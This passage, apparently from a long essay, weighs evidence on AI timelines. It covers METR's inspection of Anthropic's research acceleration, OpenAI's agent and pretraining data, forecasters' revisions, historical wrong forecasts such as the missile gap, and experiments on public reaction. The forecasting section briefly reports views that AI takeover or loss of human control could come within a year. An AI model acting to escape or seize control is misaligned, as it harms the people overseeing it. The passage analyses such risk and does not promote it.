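They also argue on political grounds that governments owe an explanation to the people whose freedom they restrict, especially when the burden falls unevenly, as it would if a government banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Saying that a forecaster puts the probability at 10% is not much of an explanation.

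Defenders reply that a decision implies some probability anyway. An official who would act at a 5% risk but does nothing is treating the risk as below 5%, whether or not anyone says so. They are right that officials still make a judgement about the risk when they refuse to use numbers, but this gives officials no reason to adopt a particular forecaster's number. A minister who has privately reached 8% also still has to justify a restriction to people who think the chance is nearly zero. Measures that are cheap, or worthwhile for other reasons, are much easier to defend to these people than expensive ones that depend entirely on the estimate.

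The objection is weaker against forecasts of capabilities. The critics accept quantitative forecasting in general, and a forecast of next year's benchmark scores can draw on several years of earlier scores. A forecast of AGI combines an extension of a measured trend with a judgement about what that trend means for real work. If the forecaster writes out the steps, readers can see which part the conclusion mainly depends on.

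The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Much of their argument concerns "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. In their full model, the versions that best fit recent progress typically assume that AI had reached the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Eight days after the forecast, OpenAI published interviews with its own researchers. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that some of them said agents still lacked research taste, while one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. The comments about taste are a reason to doubt the model's earliest dates, though the interviews were at a different company and the researchers may not be good judges of their own advantage.

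### Outside inspection

The most influential evidence of autumn 2026 came from METR's inspection of Anthropic. Its researchers studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October, and published their findings on 5 November. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

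The researchers saw much that outsiders normally cannot. According to METR's own summary, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and historical data on training efficiency and computing power. It also supplied internal surveys, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. They held about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

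The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. Overall, METR judged the current pace to be around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, a wider range than the statistical interval.

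Unreleased models affected the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported a 1.7x acceleration without the newest models. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump with the Mythos model and otherwise no change in the trend.

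To find the cause, METR first checked whether Anthropic had been increasing its training compute faster, and was confident it had not. It then estimated that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the 1.9 figure, because a benchmark index cannot show why models improved. METR relied partly on interviews, in which staff said AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and seldom by making fully autonomous contributions.

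Staff had also estimated their own gains in informal Slack polls, and those using the newest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because staff answered without much effort and partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). For example, if AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the other half, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so they are only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

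Self-reports have been wrong before, too. METR gave 16 experienced programmers real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* recounts that the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer. They were using early 2025 models, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents reported that AI had made them a median of three times as fast, but had increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is similarly skeptical of an earlier claim from Anthropic. Its author thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, but would have expected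 AGI much sooner if convinced that it was.

METR listed several reasons why its estimate might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in the rest of research. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like acceleration. The estimate could also prove too low if AI takes over more kinds of research work. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in the latest one. The confidence interval also assumes that October 2025 is the right place to divide the data. Analysts who pick the dividing point after looking at the curve will usually find a larger change than those who fix it in advance.

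A reader cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to describe its access and to say which conclusions depended on deleted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to trust METR on much of the case, and METR's researchers disagreed about parts of it.

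METR's review is better evidence than a company's own announcement. McCandlish said that METR had complete freedom over its conclusions, and one of them was unwelcome. After comparing Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, METR said the public report understated the acceleration. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read their own opinions into the data. The main weakness is that METR depends on companies for access. If companies stop inviting inspectors who reach unwelcome conclusions, later inspections will be weaker evidence, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

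### Who revised, and whether they were late

The AI Futures forecasters made the largest published revisions, including Lifland's move from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance in August of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he expected one in 2027. Lifland added that people might lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months. thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months on the current path and called for a pause. thezvi also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast.

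The AI Futures group converted METR's findings into a figure for its own model. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The group also calculated that a speed-up of this size was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

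A forecaster who sees a result they thought so unlikely should doubt the measurement as well as the model. Suppose someone starts with a 4% belief that the acceleration is real, and thinks METR would report it 80% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. Their belief should rise to 25%. To reach even odds, they would need to think the report 24 times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it isn't. One of the group's calculations leaves out this step. It keeps only the model runs that match METR's estimate, and gets a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. The forecasters acknowledge this by writing "if they're right" of METR, and their final forecasts also draw on other evidence. The February date should therefore be read as conditional on METR being correct, not as a forecast in its own right.

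thezvi argues that the revisions were overdue because, six weeks before the METR report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its document for Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A company might claim rapid progress whether or not it was making any, and an inspector with no shares in the company is less likely to. So it was reasonable for people to change their views a little on the company's word and a lot on METR's. But thezvi seems right that some people had barely changed their views at all. A claim of 1.5 times in a technical document, from a company that expects outsiders to check it, deserves more weight than a chief executive's remark in an interview.

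### Agreement among independent methods

Two independent warnings are much stronger evidence than one. With the 2% prior and the source from the earlier example, one warning raises belief to 14%, and a second from an equally good and fully independent source raises it to about 57%. If the second source only repeated the first, belief should stay at 14%. A listener therefore has to ask where each method gets its data before counting it as separate evidence.

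Lifland and colleagues published several projections for when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's records of how much of its research Claude automates gave late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. These dates are close together, but they are better seen as different ways to read similar evidence, because the automation records and the data behind the February 2027 result both come from Anthropic. An error in Anthropic's data would move several of the dates at once.

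Evidence from other organisations is more useful for this purpose, and it agrees more on direction than on size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past scores on four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, whereas METR attributed most of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research. The two findings are compatible, but neither confirms the other, since they may describe different accelerations.

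OpenAI published its own figures after the METR report. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch estimates that the industry has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's recent pace is therefore about 1.2 times the industry's, well below the 1.9 times at Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because the periods overlap and the baseline already includes the faster progress after 2024. Still, these figures give little support to the assumption that every leading company has doubled its pace.

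A second set of OpenAI data shows a far larger change. The company released the log-perplexity of 13 of its models that had completed only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

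The sevenfold increase describes only one stage of training, so it isn't necessarily a stronger result than METR's. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining at OpenAI barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of the company's progress came from later stages. Dividing by such a small earlier rate makes almost any recovery look dramatic. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test text, taken from its own code, was a small sample. Changes in how models split text into pieces may also have affected the earlier scores. The data support the view that pretraining is improving again, and they come from a different company and a different kind of measurement, but they cannot confirm the 1.9.

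Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) combined this figure with standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a line of code is as useful now as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the estimate should be lower. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

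### Demonstration

A demonstration is the most convincing evidence that a system can do something, but it comes too late for responses that take a long time to prepare. Some demonstrations are also private. For example, Anthropic's staff had been using the company's unreleased models before METR told the public about them.

A system that can do a task in a test may not be able to do it at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, covers tasks that the company's researchers actually gave to AI agents. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates varied widely by type of task: 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing software to run finished models.

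OpenAI warned that some of the improvement in these figures may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. Success rates would rise without any gain in ability if researchers learned to give agents easier work, and the figures would understate real gains if they began assigning harder work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the increases OpenAI reported in research activity do not by themselves show that science is moving faster.

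Naam argues that the gap between tests and work is a reason to distrust the near-term forecasts, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark and real research is messier. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's results would predict. This is a strong argument against treating benchmarks as a direct measure of useful work. It is a weaker argument against METR's finding about Anthropic, since AI could double a company's pace by helping people with many short tasks. Anthropic had also not released comparable data for Naam to use.

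Tests are also becoming less informative about the most capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make this point in the title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. When a model passes nearly everything on a test, its score no longer shows how much better it is than the previous model. A demonstration can then establish the model's minimum level of ability but not its maximum, which is what matters to someone worried about an imminent capability.

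### Costly signals and company interests

The usual reason for dismissing AI companies' timelines as sales talk is that the companies sell the products they forecast. At the time of METR's report, Anthropic was planning to offer shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. A company planning such a sale benefits if investors believe its models are improving quickly. Even a warning of danger can work as advertising, because a system dangerous enough to worry its makers must be powerful.

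Companies also have reasons to say less than they believe. Admitting danger invites regulation and lawsuits, and may frighten some of the same investors. It can also trigger obligations under a company's own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra read METR's report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If reporting such an acceleration would bring new obligations, a company has a motive to report a smaller one.

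Since the motives conflict, a company's actions can be more informative than its statements, provided that it would have been unlikely to take them without believing its claim. Dario Amodei's September essay calling on the industry to slow down is weak evidence by this test, since publishing it did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Stopping a training run or holding back a finished product is stronger evidence because the company gives up much more. Letting METR in was also a risk for Anthropic because it could not choose the conclusions, though its right to delete evidence reduced that risk.

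OpenAI's release of its pretraining data also partly passes the test. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He was also proposing the measure as a common industry standard, however, and a company may gain from a standard it helped design. In the report that covered its agents' success rates, OpenAI also estimated that its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October. That is better evidence that agents are useful than a staff survey in which 101 people said what they would hypothetically give up to keep them. But it is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI based the estimate on the prices it charges customers and presumably pays less itself.

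A company that risks a lot on its claim probably believes it, but the claim may still be false. Suppose a capability arrives on time 30% of the time when a company sincerely expects it and 10% of the time when the company is only pretending to. An official who thinks the company is equally likely to be sincere or pretending should put the probability of the capability arriving on time at 20%. If the company then takes a risk that a sincere company is three times as likely to take as a pretender, the official's belief in its sincerity should rise from 50% to 75%, but the probability of the capability arriving on time rises only to 25%. Sincere people in AI companies work with others who share their hopes and fears, so they can all make the same mistake.

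Official reports deserve the same scrutiny as sales talk, and METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In August the company had an upcoming share sale and an apparent reason to exaggerate its progress, yet by METR's account its public risk report understated the acceleration. An investor or official who automatically discounted the company's figures as hype would have ended up with a less accurate estimate.

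## Wrong forecasts that changed policy

Inaccurate forecasts can change government policy. During the Second World War, American scientists feared a German atomic bomb. Around 1960, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have a large force of long-range missiles, and in the early 1980s Western governments thought Japan might come to dominate computing. These fears helped start or enlarge expensive programmes, but all three proved wrong. In 1941, by contrast, a British committee correctly told Washington that an atomic bomb was feasible, but the official who received its reports locked them in a safe.

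### The German atomic bomb

Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, which is reproduced in full in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*. Einstein thought it "almost certain" that physicists would soon achieve a chain reaction in uranium. He called a bomb only "conceivable" and said it might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments. This showed that Germans were interested in uranium, but not that they were building a weapon, and Einstein gave no date for one.

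Einstein's letter to Roosevelt had little immediate effect. As Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, and the government's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000. In 1939, Enrico Fermi, whose experiments Einstein had cited, thought a bomb was unlikely. Einstein's name helped to get the president's attention, but the government spent large sums only after scientists had produced much better evidence that a bomb would work.

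Fear of Germany grew along with that evidence. German chemists had discovered fission, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. They had little way to check, because the United States had almost no reliable intelligence on the German effort until late in the war, according to the notes to *The Manhattan Project*. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led part of the American research, argued that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He assumed Germany would do what the United States would have done in its place. But the German authorities had looked at much the same physics and decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare. Their programme had foundered by the middle of 1942, just as the Americans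 were moving from research to production. Compton's fear seems to have been sincere, but it also supported his case for speeding up his own project.

The American project cost $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, or about $7 of every $1,000 that the United States spent on the war. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, notes that about 80% of this went on the plants that produced uranium-235 and plutonium, the bombs' explosive materials. He thinks this explains why Germany never came close to building a bomb. German physicists were not very far behind scientifically, but they never turned their knowledge into an industrial programme. The two countries could therefore reasonably have seemed to be in a race to someone who compared their laboratories but not their factories.

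The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded in November 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) says that British scientists had learned as early as the summer of 1943 that no German bomb was coming, but that the Americans did not accept this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wrote in early 1944 that he could not treat the British conclusion as final while any definite possibility remained that it was wrong. His caution was reasonable, because failing to find a secret programme is weak evidence that none exists. But few programmes would stop if their managers required complete proof that the threat was gone.

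The forecast of a German bomb had been a reason to start the project, but by the time Alsos disproved it, the people in charge had other reasons to finish. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project in December 1944 because Germany had no bomb. *Rotblat Account* describes why his colleagues stayed. Most often, they said they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most of the scientists had no moral doubts and were happy to let others decide how to use their work. He also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger".

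### The British report that stalled

A British scientific committee code-named MAUD had been studying the feasibility of an atomic bomb since spring 1940. In a draft report that reached Washington in July 1941, the committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, also received the British reports but did not show them to its members. In late August the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar, and asked Briggs why the British had heard almost nothing back. Oliphant was "amazed and distressed" by the answer, according to *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He took the case to the rest of the committee, to the physicist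 Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, and to Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's two most senior science administrators. The museum credits him with finally pushing the American programme forward.

Oliphant's role may have been exaggerated. Bush and Conant had already received the draft by another route in July and, according to Gosling, started work on it immediately. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, so the delay was at most about three months. Oliphant probably sped up a decision that Bush was already moving towards. Still, a report can reach the right government and have no effect if one official keeps it from his colleagues.

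The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the influence of the MAUD Committee's report to its practical plans and to the committee's high credibility with Bush, Conant and Roosevelt. The date the committee gave probably mattered too. Bush wanted to know whether uranium research would be useful in the coming war, and the MAUD Committee was the first to tell him that it could be. An American committee had already given him a later and more accurate date.

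| Forecast | When a bomb would be ready | What followed in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences committee, May 1941 | Not before 1945 | Bush was disappointed and ordered another review |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | About mid-1943 | Bush took the findings to Roosevelt |
| Compton, June 1942 | 1943 for Germany, 1944 for the United States | The project moved from research to production |
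| Bush, December 1942 | Possibly the first half of 1945, unlikely to be earlier | Roosevelt approved the full programme |

The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, so of the forecasts in the table made before the project began, the most accurate was also the least persuasive. The American committee was partly lucky, because it had discussed only a bomb that used slow neutrons, which would probably have blown itself apart before doing much damage. The MAUD Committee's date was two years off, but the committee was right that fast neutrons would make a compact bomb possible, which mattered more.

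The MAUD report also wrongly dismissed plutonium and the electromagnetic method of separating uranium. The Americans later spent $390 million on plutonium and $478 million on electromagnetic separation. The American experts who checked the report's findings in November 1941 made a larger error when they estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. The three main separation plants cost about $1 billion. The project went ahead despite serious mistakes about timing, method and cost because the report was credible on its central point.

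The report was also not the only new factor, since Roosevelt gave his written approval on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. Even in December 1942, according to the Department of Energy, no schedule could guarantee that the Americans would overtake Germany, though the German programme had already failed.

### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies later made a mistake about Soviet missiles that was much like Compton's. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and launched the first satellite. In August 1958 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had the technical and industrial capacity to have 100 ICBMs ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. A later *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, predicted 140–200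 on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief expected a number near the top of that range.

In September 1961 the agencies made what they called a "sharp downward revision". The new *National Intelligence Estimate* put the Soviet force at 10–25 intercontinental missile launchers, so the earlier forecast had been roughly 6 to 20 times too high. The new information supported what the agencies had said about medium-range missiles. They had been wrong only about intercontinental missiles, the weapon Americans feared most, largely because they treated the number the Soviets could build as a guide to the number they would build.

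The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the old figures "reasonable, although erroneous". The "gap" compared a planned American force with a projected Soviet one. American officials knew their own programme, but the Soviets did all they could to hide theirs, so anyone who assumed the worst about the Soviets could easily find a gap. In *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), the CIA argued that its estimates had contributed to the crisis without causing it, because the Soviet successes of 1957 had impressed estimators, politicians and the public. The agency was defending its own record, but the argument is plausible. A successful missile test is strong evidence that a country can build a missile, though it doesn't show how many the country intends to deploy.

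The estimates of late 1959 began a long dispute with the Air Force over the intended size and pace of the Soviet missile programme (CIA, 1975). The Air Force had an interest in higher figures, since it would operate many of the missiles that the United States built in reply, so its estimates deserved some suspicion. But discounting them would not have corrected the forecast, because the figures that the other agencies accepted were also far too high.

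Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both made policy in response to the supposed missile gap. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up two new missiles, the submarine-launched Polaris and the land-based Minuteman, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in place. As with the atomic bomb, the programme continued after the agencies withdrew the forecast, and most of the Minuteman missiles arrived years later. The forecast's share of the cost is hard to estimate, because any American government of the time would have built some of these missiles to replace older weapons.

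### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The next scare, over the computer industry, began in 1981, when the Japanese government presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers at a conference. Work started the following year. The new machines were supposed to reason with stored knowledge, using many processors in parallel, and to understand ordinary language. According to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the foreign officials who attended the conference thought Japan had found a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research, and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products.

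This was easy to believe because Japanese companies had already overtaken Western rivals in other industries. An American paper of the time, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) has put online, mentions that experience as a reason for worry and reports almost unanimous agreement that the United States had to keep its technical lead for national security. Japan's earlier success was reasonable evidence that it could manufacture computers well, but much weaker evidence that its researchers could solve unsolved problems in artificial intelligence.

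The United States responded to Japan's project in 1983 with the Strategic Computing programme, for which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned to spend about $1 billion over ten years. American companies also pooled research money in a consortium called MCC. Britain's Alvey programme had £350 million over five years. In 1984 the European Community started ESPRIT, with a first-phase budget of about 1.5 billion ECU (the currency unit that preceded the euro), half of it from industry. Japan's project cost a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, between 1982 and 1994, according to Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*. DARPA alone had planned to spend about three times that amount.

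The project had a real benefit, but it fell far short of its original goals and did not make Japan the leader in computing. A *New York Times* report on its results, which San José State University reproduces, quotes Japanese executives as saying that such programmes could be worthwhile even without useful products. One benefit, according to the report, was that the project trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science.

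Some Americans welcomed the scare while it lasted. The paper put online by the Nautilus Institute suggests that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress in computing. Researchers who already wanted more money had a reason to repeat the forecast, however strongly they believed it. Their programmes may also have been worthwhile for reasons unrelated to Japan. The *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* says that companies and universities in different European countries had almost no contact before ESPRIT, and that joint research on technologies still far from market later became the standard form of government funding. This account comes from the archive of the institute that ran the Japanese project, so it may exaggerate the project's influence.

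### When a wrong forecast justifies a sound decision

A forecast is wrong if events turn out differently from what it said, while a decision is wrong if the people who made it should have chosen differently on the evidence they had or could reasonably have obtained. One is often wrong when the other isn't, and the American decision to build the atomic bomb is probably the best example. Suppose a German monopoly of atomic weapons would have done damage equal to the entire American cost of the war, which the Pentagon later put at $288 billion. By the cost-loss rule, the $1.89 billion project was then worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb was above about 0.7%, or 1.3% if an American bomb could avert only half the damage. Nobody in 1942 had good grounds for putting the chance that low, so acting on the forecast was reasonable even though it turned out to be wrong.

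The same calculation gives a different result for late 1944. By then the chance of a German bomb was close to zero, so preventing one no longer justified even a small further cost. The United States had already built most of the factories, and the money spent was irrelevant to whether it should continue. The case for finishing depended on the remaining cost and on what the bomb would do in the war with Japan. Some of the scientists had joined because of Hitler and might have judged that case differently, but few seem to have treated it as a new decision.

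The response to the missile gap is harder to defend, because better information was within reach. Photographs from aircraft and satellites eventually settled whether the gap existed. When an estimate rests on what a rival could do, finding out what the rival is actually doing may be worth more than responding faster. A build-up takes years and can provoke the rival into building more, a danger people now raise about the race between AI developers. Kennedy could not have waited indefinitely for photographs, but he could commit money in stages and reconsider as they came in. His administration's decisions after September 1961, when it knew the Soviet force was small, are therefore the most open to criticism.

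A false alarm about a foreign rival wastes little money if the research it prompts is worth funding anyway, but it wastes the whole budget if the only benefit is matching the rival. The Western programmes that responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project fell somewhere in between. They trained people and created lasting partnerships, but fear of Japan probably also drew money towards the same poorly chosen kinds of computing that Japan was funding.

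Even Germany may have made a sound decision for a partly wrong reason. Its leaders thought nobody was likely to succeed in building a bomb, but the Americans did. However, the war in Europe ended two months before the first American test, and a German programme would have had fewer resources and been under heavy bombing, so it would almost certainly have finished too late to matter.

### What famous cases can and cannot show

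The people who acted in these cases faced a rival that could plausibly do what they feared, heard the warning from someone they respected, and thought the possible loss too large to risk. When all three conditions hold, decision-makers may not ask for much evidence that the rival is trying. Compton had no intelligence on the German bomb, the early missile estimates were based on industrial capacity, and Western governments took a Japanese plan as a sign of what Japan would achieve. The MAUD report met the same conditions but stalled in Briggs's office, so the messenger must also reach someone with the authority and desire to act.

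These cases prove that an inaccurate forecast can change policy, but they don't show how often this happens. Historians and journalists pick them because they are famous, partly for the amount of money spent on a mistake. Wrong forecasts that everyone ignored are less likely to be studied because they produced no factories or missiles.

A made-up example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose experts make 1,000 forecasts about rivals' technology, of which 100 are accurate, and governments act on half of the accurate ones and 5% of the others. Governments are then ten times as likely to act on an accurate forecast as on an inaccurate one, but because most forecasts are inaccurate, they act on 50 accurate forecasts and 45 inaccurate ones. A historian who studied only the forecasts that changed policy would find that nearly half were wrong, and might conclude that accuracy makes little difference.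 If wrong forecasts that changed policy are also twice as likely to become famous as accurate ones that did, they will make up 64% of the famous cases.

A forecast's effect is also difficult to separate from the effects of other events. Roosevelt approved the bomb after Pearl Harbor, the missile estimates followed the shock of the first satellite, and many American officials wanted to fund computing research whatever Japan did. Measuring what the forecasts contributed would require a comparison with similar governments that faced the same events without hearing the forecast, and such governments are rare. The cases also offer little evidence about warnings that involve no rival. Fear of losing a race makes people want to build a technology faster, whereas heeding a warning that the technology itself is dangerous means slowing down. A government that readily believes the first kind of warning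 may be much harder to convince of the second.

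## Whether hearing a timeline changes what people and investors do

Researchers can show a forecast to some randomly chosen people and not to others, a comparison that history rarely allows with governments. A timeline affects what someone does only if they hear the date, believe it enough to change their own expectations, and then act on the change. Many people never hear one. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 40% of nearly 3,000 people questioned around the end of 2024 said they had read even one news article or blog post on automation or AI. Experiments give the forecast directly to the people in the treatment group, so they mainly test belief and action.

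### An experiment with three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test in March 2024, with 2,440 US adults randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten a wide range of jobs, including those of software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups was given a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI", either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's would be automated, said how confident they were, and rated their worry about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as limits on automation, retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

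UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports in its abstract that shorter timelines generally increased neither concern about job loss nor support for any of these policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) calls the rise in concern modest and says that people who read a forecast expected automation only somewhat sooner. It also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract or with the article's statement that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly.

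Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more than the 2026 one because it was easier to believe. This is plausible, since a reader in March 2024 had to imagine AI replacing nurses and teachers in under three years to accept the 2026 date. But a statistically significant rise in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. Also, a 48-year-old respondent would be 84 in 2060 and have little reason to fear for their own job. The experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so it cannot show whether credibility explains the result.

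The experiment could also have missed modest effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, comparing two such groups would detect a true difference of 10 percentage points about 94% of the time, but a 4-point difference only about 29% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an earlier date does not greatly change public opinion, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect.

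Existing beliefs probably explain some of the indifference. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey in which only 28.4% of 1,026 respondents expected AI ever to do all types of jobs as well as people. Most of the others would have to stop believing that this will never happen before they could accept an early date. Yet 40.9% expected AI to cause a major rise in unemployment. Some people evidently fear for jobs without expecting the capability that most timelines describe, so a new date for that capability gives them little reason to change their minds.

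Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) found in *The End of Work Feels Near* that most respondents in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Concern fell when the researchers gave people scientific findings about the likely effects on work, though the response depended on what people already believed.

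### From opinions to signatures

In October and November 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and also gave them a task. A control group read nothing, while the others read a statement by a fictitious politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. None of the statements depended on a date, so the experiment tests the effect of political narratives rather than timelines.

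In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change from the control group, in percentage points.

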